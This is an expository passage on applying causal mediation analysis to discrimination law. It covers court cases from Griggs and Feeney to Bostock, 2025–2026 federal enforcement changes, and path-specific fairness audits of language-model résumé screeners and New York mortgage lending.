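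If we treat passing the test as the mediator and assume no confounding, the total effect of changing from white to Black on the chance of promotion is +9.4 points. The natural direct effect is +20.1 points, because Black candidates who passed were much more likely to be promoted than white candidates who passed. The appeals court attributed this to an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed. The natural indirect effect, through the test, is −4.3 points. The test's estimated harm is larger with Black candidates as the baseline. If they had passed at the white rate and the state had promoted the same share of those who passed, 33.7% would have become supervisors instead of 22.9%, or about five more people, provided there were enough posts.

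The Court rejected the defence five to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects "any individual" from barriers to employment opportunities, and that an employer cannot justify discrimination against some Black employees by treating others well. The generous promotions did not help the four plaintiffs, because the test had already eliminated them.

Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs had used group figures to prove discrimination, the state should be able to answer with group figures of its own. Under Pearl's formulas, a harmful path and a favourable total effect can exist together, so the majority's position is coherent. The formulas do not determine which of the two a court should use. Brennan based that choice on the statute, which refers to opportunities as well as jobs.

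Powell's point is stronger as an objection about individual harm, but the numbers still partly support the plaintiffs. Of the 48 Black candidates, 22 failed, compared with about 10 if they had failed at the white rate. Assuming that no Black candidate who passed would have failed if white, roughly 12 of the 22, or 55%, failed because of whatever caused the racial gap. This probability of necessity is far higher than the 13% for the rejected Harvard applicant. However, it concerns only the test, and a candidate who passed still had less than a 50% chance of promotion.

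### Neutral rules chosen on purpose

In 1910 Oklahoma introduced a literacy test for voters but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1866, or whose ancestors had. Few Black Americans could vote then, so this "grandfather clause" exempted most white voters from the test but very few Black voters. The Supreme Court struck it down in Guinn v. United States in 1915.

The grandfather clause was intentionally discriminatory, but an honest registrar could apply it without considering a voter's race. Race affected the exemption only through the ancestor's right to vote, so with ancestry as the mediator the natural direct effect is zero, as it was at Duke Power.

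The model leaves out the intention because the rule is fixed in it. Oklahoma's politicians acted on race earlier, when they chose the rule. To represent that choice, the analyst needs a second model in which the rule is the outcome. The analyst can then ask whether the politicians would have adopted the clause if Black and white residents had been equally likely to have a qualifying ancestor. Changing one voter's race in the first model does not answer this question, because the rule stays the same.

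American courts deal with the choice of rule by asking about purpose. In Washington v. Davis (1976), which concerned a verbal test for police recruits, the Supreme Court held that a disparity alone does not violate the Equal Protection Clause. The following year, in Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp., a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially mixed housing. The Court held that race need not be the only purpose, or even the main one, and described the evidence that judges should consider:

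- the size of the effect on the group
- the history of the decision and the events leading up to it
- departures from the usual procedures or priorities
- what the decision-makers said at the time

The developers lost because they could not prove a racial purpose.

Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979) set a demanding standard for what counts as purpose. Massachusetts gave veterans who passed a civil service examination priority over all non-veterans, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney came second in one examination but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Legislators must have known that the rule would shut women out of many jobs, but the Court required proof that they had chosen it at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

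By these standards, Duke Power's diploma requirement of 1955 looks fairly innocent, because the company already excluded Black workers openly and did not need a proxy. The tests are harder to explain, because the company introduced them on the day open exclusion became illegal, without studying whether they predicted performance. A court might have inferred a racial purpose from this, but the lower courts did not, and under Griggs the plaintiffs did not have to prove one.

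An employer that adopts a neutral requirement to exclude a group is liable for disparate treatment, and under the statute business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. The same principle applies when the employer means to help a minority. In Ricci, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion examination on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Yet if one successful white candidate had been Black, with the same score, the city would almost certainly still have discarded the results. His own race had almost no direct effect on the decision, because the city acted on the racial pattern of the whole list.

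### Pension age and the swimming pool

British law has treated one such proxy as direct discrimination regardless of purpose. In 1985 Peter James and his wife, both aged 61, visited a swimming pool in Eastleigh, in southern England. She got in free and he paid 75p. The council gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, because it wanted to help people who were no longer earning.

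In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that this was direct sex discrimination. The majority asked whether James would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and disregarded the council's good motive. The dissenters thought the council's reason mattered and that its reason was need.

Pearl's formula can support either side, depending on the graph. If the mediator is pension status, the direct effect is zero, because the council treated all pensioners alike. If the mediator is age, sex has a direct effect, because a 61-year-old man treated as a woman would have swum for free. Lord Bridge's opinion for the majority supports the second graph. He described "pensionable age" as shorthand for the two pension ages, so a council using the phrase in effect applied one age limit to men and another to women.

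The second graph is better here because a statute made pension status depend on sex. Between the ages of 60 and 64, every woman qualified and no man did. Duke Power's diploma requirement did not divide people by race so exactly, since 12% of Black men met it and 66% of white men failed it. Similarly, some veterans in Massachusetts were women. In Britain, employers can still be liable for using these looser proxies, but for indirect discrimination, which they can justify.

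The contrast with Feeney is less sharp than it seems, because American courts also disregard good motives when a rule openly distinguishes between men and women. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1991 when it rejected a battery maker's policy of keeping fertile women away from lead. American courts ask about purpose only when the rule is neutral, so an American judge could reach the same result as the House of Lords by deciding that a rule based on unequal pension ages is not neutral.

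### Federal enforcement since 2025

President Trump's April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It gave enforcement low priority and told the attorney general and the chair of the EEOC to review all their pending disparate-impact cases within 45 days. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The order also asked for guidance on equal access to jobs for people without a college education, an issue similar to the one Duke Power's workers raised.

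The opinion of June 2026 goes further into the three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, so that a disparity matters only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. It would make each step easier for employers:

- At the first step, the plaintiff must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, not "external factors" or the employer's other practices.
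- At the second, the employer only has to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- At the third, the plaintiff needs specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well.

Duke Power might have won under this version. Its vice president's belief that diplomas would improve the workforce could count as a rational purpose. If segregated schools are an external factor, the plaintiffs might have failed at the first step. The Justice Department's summary also lists identifying the alternative as a requirement for anyone bringing a claim, but the statute requires it only after the employer has justified its practice.

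Agencies have meanwhile withdrawn much of their own disparate-impact policy:

- In December 2025, the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI.
- On June 30, 2026, the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
- On July 21, the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers give the race and sex of their staff, a vote dated by Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*.
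- Later in July, the Education Department rescinded its own rule for schools, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

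None of this changes the statute, which defines a "complaining party" to include private individuals as well as the EEOC and the attorney general. A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency declines to act. Judges must follow Griggs and Teal but not the June opinion, so an employer that relied on the opinion to adopt an unvalidated test could still lose a private suit.

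Private plaintiffs face practical obstacles. In a disparate-impact case they can recover lost pay and obtain an order ending the practice, but Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Lawyers therefore have less reason to take on an expensive statistical case. Ending the annual workforce reports would also make suspicious patterns harder to notice. This would matter less once a suit had begun, because the reports do not contain pass rates, and plaintiffs can ask the court to order the employer to disclose those rates.

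Opponents of Griggs want the Supreme Court to overrule it. Morenoff (2026) argues in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that Congress rejected disparate impact in 1964. Early that year, an Illinois official had barred Motorola from using an aptitude test that Black applicants failed more often than white ones. Senators feared that Title VII would lead to similar bans, and Everett Dirksen secured changes, including the addition of "intentionally" to the section on remedies. Morenoff also points out that Griggs cited only one subsection of Title VII as its basis, in a footnote and without explanation. In Griggs, Burger read the same debates as showing that Congress wanted to protect only job-related tests.

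Morenoff's argument is stronger for the 1964 Act as passed than for the law today. He says the 1991 amendments left the Act's prohibitions unchanged, so no Congress has ever outlawed disparate impact. But those amendments set out when "an unlawful employment practice based on disparate impact is established", words that would have no purpose if such a practice were lawful. Overruling Griggs would not remove that provision, so the Court would also have to find it unconstitutional or, like the Office of Legal Counsel, interpret it so narrowly that few plaintiffs could use it.

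## Automated résumé screening and credit scoring: separating allowed from forbidden paths

Duke Power's diploma requirement was a single rule that anyone could read. Software that scores résumés or loan applications may combine hundreds of details, and its developers often remove race and sex from the data. If a program never receives an applicant's race, and the analyst treats all its inputs as mediators, race has no direct effect on its decisions.

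Race can still influence the decisions through proxies such as names and addresses. A program trained to imitate recruiters who preferred white applicants can learn to prefer the neighbourhoods where white applicants live. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that maximises profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods.

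Pearl's natural indirect effect would include this influence but mix it with the influence of experience or income, which an employer or lender may have good reason to consider. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that only the part of the effect that travels along forbidden paths should count as discrimination.

Ferrara describes a test that shows why some distinction between allowed and forbidden paths is necessary. The test trains a second program to guess the protected attribute from how much each detail contributed to the first program's scores. Accurate guesses show that traces of the attribute remain, but the guesses would also be accurate if the first program gave ordinary credit for experience and men had more of it.

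### Following one path through the graph

Suppose a screening program receives each applicant's address and experience, but not race. The graph has four arrows: race → address, race → experience, address → invitation and experience → invitation. An auditor regards the path through address as forbidden and the path through experience as allowed.

Pearl's 2001 paper shows how to isolate one path. In each equation, the analyst checks every arrow that leads into the variable. If the arrow lies on a chosen path, the analyst uses the value that its cause would have after the attribute changes. For every other arrow, the analyst uses the baseline value. Writing A for address and Q for experience, the effect along race → address → invitation is:

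E[f_Y(A_Black, Q_white, u_Y) − f_Y(A_white, Q_white, u_Y)]

Suppose the program invites exactly those applicants who live in the northern district and have five years' experience. Of white applicants, 60% live in the district and 50% have the experience. Of Black applicants, 30% live there and 40% have the experience. Within each race, address and experience are unrelated, so the program invites 30% of white applicants. If white applicants were as likely to live in the district as Black applicants are, it would invite 15% of them, so the effect along the forbidden path is −15 percentage points. If instead only their experience matched that of Black applicants, it would invite 24%, an effect of −6 points. Changing both would lower the rate to 12%, so the total effect is −18 points. As in the hiring example, this differs from the sum of the separate effects, which is −21 points.

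If there is no hidden confounding, an analyst can calculate the −15 points from ordinary records. The analyst takes the invitation rate for each combination of address and experience, and weights it by how common that address is among Black applicants and how common that experience is among white applicants.

This method fails if address also affects experience, for example because most of the jobs are in the northern district. Suppose race now affects experience only through address, and 80% of people in the district have five years' experience, compared with 30% of people elsewhere. The program invites 48% of white applicants (0.6 × 80%) and 24% of Black applicants (0.3 × 80%). The forbidden path is still race → address → invitation, while race → address → experience → invitation is allowed.

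Pearl's rule now requires two addresses for the same person. The equation for the invitation uses the address the person would have if Black, and the equation for experience uses the address the same person would have if white. The answer depends on how the two addresses go together, and the table shows two possibilities for 100 people:

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would live in the district whatever their race | 30 | 0 |
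| Only if white | 30 | 60 |
| Only if Black | 0 | 30 |
| Would live elsewhere whatever their race | 40 | 10 |
| Invited after changing the forbidden path only | 24 | 9 |
| Effect along the forbidden path | −24 points | −39 points |

Under both possibilities, 30 people would have a northern address if Black. Under possibility 1, they would also live there if white, so 80% of them have the experience and 24 get invitations. Under possibility 2, they would live elsewhere if white, so 30% have the experience and 9 get invitations.

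Possibility 2 is far-fetched, but no data can rule it out, because the records would be identical, and so would the results of any experiment that assigned people a race and an address. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that the same problem arises whenever a chosen path and an unchosen path run together from the attribute to a shared variable and then separate. They called the shared variable a recanting witness.

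The auditor could avoid the problem by forbidding every path through address, including the one that continues through experience. The calculation would then need only one address at a time for each person. But the auditor would be choosing which paths to forbid based on what can be calculated, and an employer could reasonably object that experience should count the same wherever the applicant gained it.

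### Five ways of drawing the line

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard called counterfactual fairness in 2017. Suppose an applicant has attribute a and other recorded characteristics w. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if changing the attribute to any other value a′ would not change the distribution of predictions for that applicant:

P(Ŷ_a = y | a, w) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | a, w)

Kusner's standard allows the attribute no total effect on the decision, because changing the attribute also changes everything it causes. Beth, in the earlier scoring example, had three years less experience than she would have had as a man. To satisfy the standard, her employer would have to ignore experience or credit her with the missing three years. American law requires neither. Griggs did not require employers to compensate for earlier disadvantages, and Title VII forbids them to adjust employment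 test scores by sex.

Discrimination can also occur when the total effect is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company where women's better work would earn them one unit more than men, but a biased executive adds one unit to men's pay. Each employee would earn the same as a man or as a woman, so the salaries are counterfactually fair. But a woman would earn one unit more if the executive treated her as a man and her work stayed the same. The judges in Carson's case made this second comparison.

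Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, also in 2017, allow some paths. They call a variable "resolving" if its influence on the decision is acceptable even though the attribute affects it, as many people would say of department choice at Berkeley. Any path from the attribute to the decision that avoids all resolving variables counts as unresolved discrimination. For proxies, they propose a separate test, in which decisions should stay the same when the proxy is set to different values, such as giving every applicant one address and then another. This test doesn't change anyone's race, so it doesn't need to combine two hypothetical lives.

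In 2018, Razieh Nabi and Shpitser defined discrimination as the path-specific effect along disallowed paths. They proposed fitting a model as closely as possible to the data while keeping that effect within a chosen tolerance. Their approach measures the size of the effect, whereas checking for resolving variables only shows whether a suspect path exists. It works only when the analyst can calculate the effect, which a recanting witness prevents.

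Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim, also in 2018, began with the gap that an auditor actually observes. Part of it may not be an effect of race at all. If Black applicants are younger on average and a program prefers older applicants, race and the decision are correlated through age even if race does not cause age. Zhang and Bareinboim called this the spurious part. Writing W for the mediators, and following the version in Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, the three parts are:

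- Direct: DE = P(y_{Black, W_white} | white) − P(y | white)
- Indirect: IE = P(y_{Black, W_white} | white) − P(y_Black | white)
- Spurious: SE = P(y_Black | white) − P(y | Black)

The observed gap, P(y | Black) − P(y | white), equals DE − IE − SE. Suppose a program invites 50% of white applicants. Treating them as Black lowers this to 45%, and changing their mediators as well lowers it to 38%. The rate for actual Black applicants is 35%. The gap is −15 points, of which −5 is direct, −7 comes from the mediators and −3 is spurious. The formula subtracts IE and SE because they measure the change in the opposite direction.

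Plečko and Bareinboim turned these parts into a procedure for auditors. The auditor sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. The auditor doesn't need to draw the arrows within a group, but has to assume that no hidden factor confounds the groups. The auditor also lists the variables that business necessity excuses, which in the basic version can be the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. The auditor then tests whether the direct effect and any unexcused part differ from zero.

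To avoid choosing a baseline, the procedure averages the effects in both directions. For the six Berkeley departments, the direct effect is 7.1 points with men as the baseline and almost zero with women as the baseline, so the average would be about 3.6 points in women's favour. The average is convenient for comparing universities, but it is not the right figure for a rejected man or a rejected woman.

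### Language models that score résumés

Two studies from 2026 applied these ideas to hiring and lending. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tested language models as résumé screeners. Real résumés rarely record an applicant's race, and experiments that vary the names on résumés break the usual links between sex, race and qualifications. The researchers therefore generated 60,884 artificial résumés in which those links match the US population.

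The researchers began with census survey records of the sex, race, age, state and education of workers aged 18 to 44 in five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They used a long-running household survey to add realistic years of experience. They drew first names according to sex and age, and surnames according to race, then turned each profile into a résumé by fixed rules. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability. Some models received text, and others images with or without a synthetic photograph of the applicant.

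Yu and colleagues divided the mediators into a business-necessity path (education and experience) and what they call the redlining path (name and state). They count every path through name or state as redlining, even if it continues through qualifications, which avoids the recanting witness problem. They take women as the baseline, so positive numbers below favour men. They also measure the indirect effect after changing the applicant's sex in the scoring, which makes the parts add up to the total.

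| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Name and state | Education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants, text | +1.1 | +5.3 | −6.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers, text | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, construction labourers, text | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, image without photo | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
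| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, image with photo | +7.2 | +7.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

They ran 120 such tests, covering both sex and race. In 80 of them, the résumés had no photo and did not state the applicant's sex or race, yet 49 still showed a statistically significant direct effect. Chance alone would produce about four. They conclude that the models inferred the applicant's sex or race from other details and used it directly.

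But a résumé without a photo contains nothing that could carry a direct effect. The rules that generated it used only the recorded variables, so the text stays the same whenever those variables do. The measured direct effect probably appeared because the analysis held the variables fixed only roughly. To get stable estimates, the researchers grouped first names as typical of men, typical of women or neutral, along with a rough age category, and reduced the states to four regions and education to three levels. If a model scored "James" differently from other names in the same group, the difference could appear as a direct effect. In addition, few men have names typical of women, so the analysis has little data on how a model would score them.

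This seems to matter for the accountants' results. The direct effect of +5.3 points and the name-and-state effect of −6.2 points nearly cancel, which could happen if the analysis had split one small effect incorrectly between the two paths. Their sum, −1.0 points, is more credible than either estimate alone.

This objection doesn't undermine the result for software developers, because both parts have the same sign. GPT-4o-mini gave men and women almost the same average score. Men gained 1.6 points through education and experience and lost about 1.7 points through everything else, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have found nothing wrong. Direct and indirect effects cancelled in this way in 6 of the 120 tests.

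Adding a photograph raised InternVL2-8B's preference for male construction labourers from 0.1 points to 7.2. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of the 20 comparisons with and without a photo. The photo was not among the mediators, so its influence belongs to the direct effect here, though the generated faces may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses.

Most of the other effects are small, and they are effects on scores rather than on job offers. Whether one point matters depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off. The artificial résumés also carry weaker signals of race than real ones, because first names did not depend on race and a state reveals much less about race than a street address does. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures may not hold for the systems employers buy now. There is also no independent measure of each model's bias to check the estimates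 against. Yu and colleagues suggest building models with a known bias and testing whether the method recovers it.

### Mortgage applications in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) uses real lender decisions on 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Black applicants had lower incomes, more debt relative to income and larger loans relative to property value. The paper examines how much of the gap in refusals came from these financial differences.

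The natural direct effect would require each Black or white applicant's finances under the other race. Rajamanickam replaces it with an interventional direct effect, which gives each applicant finances drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. Writing m for finances and w for neighbourhood characteristics, the formula is:

IDE = Σ_{m,w} [E(Y | Black, m, w) − E(Y | white, m, w)] × P(m | white, w) × P(w)

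In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the natural direct effect could be −12, −18 or −24 points, depending on who would hold a qualification in both hypothetical worlds. If we instead distribute men's qualifications at random, the interventional effect is −18 points in every case. Its advantage is that it describes a lottery someone could in principle run, so it does not depend on how each person's qualifications in one world match those in the other.

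Rajamanickam estimates a total effect of 7.9 points from a sample of 30,000 applications, with a direct effect of 1.9 and an indirect effect of 6.1. About 77% of the gap therefore appears to come through finances. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so the direct effect could account for 1% to 46% of the total.

*Decomposing Discrimination* makes two further claims for the substitute, and both are wrong. One is that the formula works even if hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. The proof assumes that the outcomes of applicants with certain finances match the outcomes everyone would have with those finances, which isn't the case when there is a hidden factor of this kind. The earlier degree example, in which nobody recorded applicants' persistence, meets all the stated conditions,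 yet the formula gives a 50-point direct effect in women's favour when the true effect is zero.

The other claim is that the estimate is a lower bound on the natural direct effect if worse finances never improve anyone's chances. This also fails in the example of the 100 applicants. Even if a qualification never hurts anyone's chances there, the natural effect can be 12 points or 24 points when the interventional effect is 18. The 1.9-point figure is therefore an ordinary estimate rather than a lower bound, and it assumes no hidden confounding.

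The public records do not include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate on approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for each refusal. The mediator is therefore partly a product of the decision being studied, like Harvard's personal rating. If a lender turned down a Black applicant because of race but gave credit history as the reason, the analysis would record a poor credit score and could count the refusal as an indirect effect.

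The analysis also makes the questionable assumption that race does not affect neighbourhood, which it treats as a background variable. Black applicants applied in areas where 58% of residents on average belonged to minorities, compared with 27% for white applicants. The total therefore omits any effect of race through neighbourhood, including redlining. Rajamanickam acknowledges that some of the background variables may be mediators. The paper is about credit decisions driven by artificial intelligence, but it does not separate lenders that used such models from those that did not. It measures mortgage lending in New York, and at most shows how someone might audit a model.

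### Path labels and legal claims

Rajamanickam equates the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law on discrimination in lending. Plečko and Bareinboim treat a direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment and an unexcused indirect or spurious effect as evidence of disparate impact.

The direct effect is at most evidence of disparate treatment. In one causal analysis of 2018 census data about government employees, men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. The analysis estimated a direct effect of about $10,000 and reported it as evidence of disparate treatment. But the data don't describe any particular pay decision, and the direct effect includes every relevant difference that the variables for family, education and work failed to record. A plaintiff would still have to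 show that an employer paid her less because she was a woman. An employer that deliberately picks a proxy for sex also commits disparate treatment, even if the direct effect is zero.

Plaintiffs in disparate impact cases can challenge a requirement without showing why two groups differ, so a framework that includes the spurious part is closer to the law than Pearl's indirect effect alone. The path method fits business necessity less well, because an employer has to justify a particular requirement for a particular job, whereas the method labels a variable as allowed or forbidden. Yu and colleagues put education on the allowed path for all five occupations, including construction labourers, and by that rule Duke Power's diploma requirement would have been lawful.

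Their forbidden path, by contrast, may sometimes be lawful. They describe the use of name or address as impermissible under Title VII, but the statute lists neither. A hospital might prefer nurses who live in its state because they already hold a licence there. If that preference excluded more Black applicants than white ones, the hospital could try to justify it like any other neutral practice.

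Plečko and Bareinboim later moved closer to the legal test by also limiting effects along the allowed paths. They argue that an effect along an allowed path should be as large in the predictions as it is in the real outcome. If a difference in experience raises one group's actual job performance by three points, it should raise that group's predicted scores by three points, not six. A program could then fail the audit by giving a legitimate qualification too much weight.

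Courts in Broward County, Florida, use a program called COMPAS to predict whether people will reoffend. One analysis found that being non-white rather than white had a direct effect of 6 points on the predictions but almost none on actual reoffending. The effect through criminal records and charges was 7.7 points in the predictions and 5.1 in reoffending. Even if a court allowed that path, the company that makes COMPAS would have to explain the extra 2.6 points. The data on reoffending may partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, which would make the comparison less reliable.

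A court could decide many lawsuits over software without the decomposition, and so without an estimate of how race affects where people live. To test whether a program treats applicants differently by name or address, an expert can change that detail in real applications and run the program again. The same test is impossible with a human recruiter, who would remember the first version. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first needs the selection rates for each group. The employer then needs evidence that the scores predict performance. At the third step, the plaintiff can remove the address from the program's inputs, retrain it, and compare its accuracy and its effect on each group.

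The decomposition is more useful when harmful and favourable paths cancel, as they did for GPT-4o-mini and software developers. Overall selection rates might then show no disparity, and the plaintiff would need to know which part of the program to challenge. The decomposition would also matter more if courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that plaintiffs must separate an employer's own contribution from "external factors". Plaintiffs would then have to prove something close to a path-specific effect, with all the assumptions this involves.

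### Who chooses the paths

Plečko and Bareinboim leave the choice of allowed paths to others, and expect that social consensus and legal requirements will usually settle it. In their COMPAS example, they imagine that a court has ruled that predictions may reflect age and sex but not criminal records. They call this selection arbitrary, and a different ruling could have changed what counted as a violation.

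Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, doubt that the answers deserve the authority institutions may give them. They argue that causal methods move value judgements elsewhere without removing them. Someone has to decide which mechanisms to include in the graph, whether education measures merit or past disadvantage, and which paths are acceptable. Once the graph exists, these decisions can look like facts about the world.

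They also ran three algorithms that try to infer causal arrows from correlations on a standard set of US census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each algorithm produced a different graph. One found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, through variables such as marital status and working hours. Another kept the direct arrow from sex but found no path from race to income. The third could establish a complete path only from marital status. An auditor who used only the second algorithm might have reported that race does not affect income.

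This is a warning against one way of building graphs, and Zanna and colleagues present it only as an illustration. A competent analyst would also use existing knowledge of employment, such as the fact that sex comes before occupation. But that knowledge does not determine every arrow in the graph, and it cannot supply unrecorded variables such as inherited wealth or past discrimination.

One proposal is to attach a "Causal Card" to every claim about fairness. The card would list the assumptions and what the model leaves out, state whether other plausible models give the same result, and label the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. Analysts would write the card, while lawyers, outside experts and the people affected would help judge which paths are acceptable. Nobody has yet tested whether such cards change decisions. A court also has less freedom than a regulator to leave a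 question unresolved, because it has to rule for one side.

Defenders of the path method can reply that every measure of fairness involves choosing which paths to allow, and that theirs at least makes the choice explicit. Plečko and Bareinboim support this by comparing two popular measures. Statistical parity, which requires a program to give each group favourable predictions at the same rate, amounts to forbidding every path. Predictive parity requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group, which amounts to allowing every path. People who argue over the two measures are often disagreeing about which differences between groups a decision may reflect, and a list of allowed paths lets them argue about that directly.

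The reply is persuasive about values, because two people who disagree about whether a lender may consider neighbourhood can see exactly where they differ. It is less persuasive about facts, because even if they agreed that the path is forbidden, they could still have no reliable way to measure its effect, as the mortgage study shows. Listing the allowed paths also gives no one the authority to choose them. A software company that marks education as "business necessity" in its own audit is assuming that education is related to job performance, which Duke Power failed to prove about its own diploma requirement.

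## Comcast and Bostock: the but-for test and what it holds fixed

An audit of screening software measures average effects over thousands of applicants, but a court hearing a disparate-treatment claim usually has one plaintiff and must decide whether race or sex made the difference in that person's case. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained how to decide this in two 2020 Supreme Court opinions, Comcast and Bostock. He described the but-for standard in terms very close to Pearl's direct effect.

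### If the plaintiff had been white

Byron Allen, an African American entrepreneur, owned Entertainment Studios Network, which had seven television networks. For years the cable company Comcast refused to carry them, citing weak demand, limited bandwidth and a preference for news and sports. Allen's company sued for billions of dollars, alleging that these reasons were a pretext and that Comcast disfavoured media companies owned entirely by African Americans.

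The suit relied on Section 1981, part of an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The trial court dismissed it because the company suing had not plausibly alleged that Comcast would have signed a contract but for race. An appeals court revived it, holding that race only had to play "some role" in Comcast's decision.

In Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously required but-for causation. Gorsuch reasoned that a promise of the "same" right calls for a comparison with "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white". If Comcast would have given a white owner the same answer, Allen's company had the same right as a white-owned one. At the outset, usually before seeing any of the defendant's records, the plaintiff has to allege facts that make it plausible that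 the answer would have been different, and then prove it at trial. The justices did not decide whether Allen's company had alleged enough, and sent the case back to the appeals court.

The Court also left open which outcome race has to affect. Comcast argued that the 1866 law covers only the final decision to make or refuse a contract. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that a lender could then require one reference letter from white borrowers and five from Black borrowers. In a causal model, this is a dispute about which outcome to use as Y. If a Black borrower supplies all five letters and gets the loan, race has no effect on the loan, but it has a direct effect on the number of letters the lender requires.

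### Changing one thing at a time

Three months later, in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), six Supreme Court justices applied the but-for standard to Title VII. The county had fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company had fired an instructor, Donald Zarda, days after he mentioned being gay. A funeral home had fired Aimee Stephens, who presented as a man when it hired her, after she wrote that she planned to live and work as a woman. For the appeal, the employers accepted that they had fired the three for being gay or transgender.

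Gorsuch wrote that the words "because of" in Title VII require a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. If a crash happens because one driver ran a red light and another failed to signal a turn, both may be but-for causes. An employee's sex therefore does not have to be the only or main reason for a dismissal.

Gorsuch presented the but-for standard as a long-established rule borrowed from tort law. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, disputes this history. Sperino argues that the Court is applying a new canon of interpretation, under which it assumes that Congress meant but-for causation whenever a statute uses causal language. According to Sperino, the canon did not exist until 2013 and was not certain until 2020. If so, Congress could hardly have relied on it when it wrote Title VII in 1964.

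The but-for test is almost the same as Pearl's direct effect for one person, with the plaintiff's actual sex as the baseline. Anna would have got the job if she had received the bonus given to men, so her sex was a but-for cause of her rejection.

The sentence from Comcast lacks the condition, added by the judges in Carson's case, that everything else must stay the same. Read literally, it could describe a total effect. For example, if Beth had been a man, she would have had three more years' experience and got the job, even though the bonus alone would not have been enough. Bostock is closer to Pearl's formula, because Gorsuch compared two employees who are "materially identical in all respects" except their sex.

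Even so, a but-for cause need not be anyone's reason for acting. In *Bostock Was Bogus*, Berman and Krishnamurthi (2021) imagine Libby, a member of the Libertarian Party, who stops at a party meeting on the way to a restaurant and arrives just after the last table has been taken. If Libby had not been a party member, Libby would have eaten there. But the restaurant knew nothing about Libby's politics, so a claim of political discrimination would be absurd.

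Pearl's direct effect gives the right answer here if the model includes arrival time. If we keep Libby's arrival time and change only the party, the restaurant still has no table, so the direct effect is zero. A court that applied the but-for test without holding anything fixed would get this case wrong.

The direct effect does not measure intention, however, as the Harvard trial showed. In Bostock, Gorsuch wrote that a difference in treatment must be intentional to count as disparate treatment. He then explained that an employer intentionally relies on sex "if changing the employee's sex would have yielded a different choice". The two statements do not quite match, because unconscious bias can also change the choice. The employers had acted deliberately, so the justices did not have to resolve the mismatch.

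### From an average to one plaintiff

Gorsuch insisted that Title VII protects individuals rather than groups. In one of his examples, an employer fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. Each would have kept the job if they had been the other sex. If keeping the job counts as 1 and losing it counts as 0, the effect of changing from male to female is −1 for Hannah and +1 for Bob. These effects average to zero, even though the employer has violated Title VII twice.

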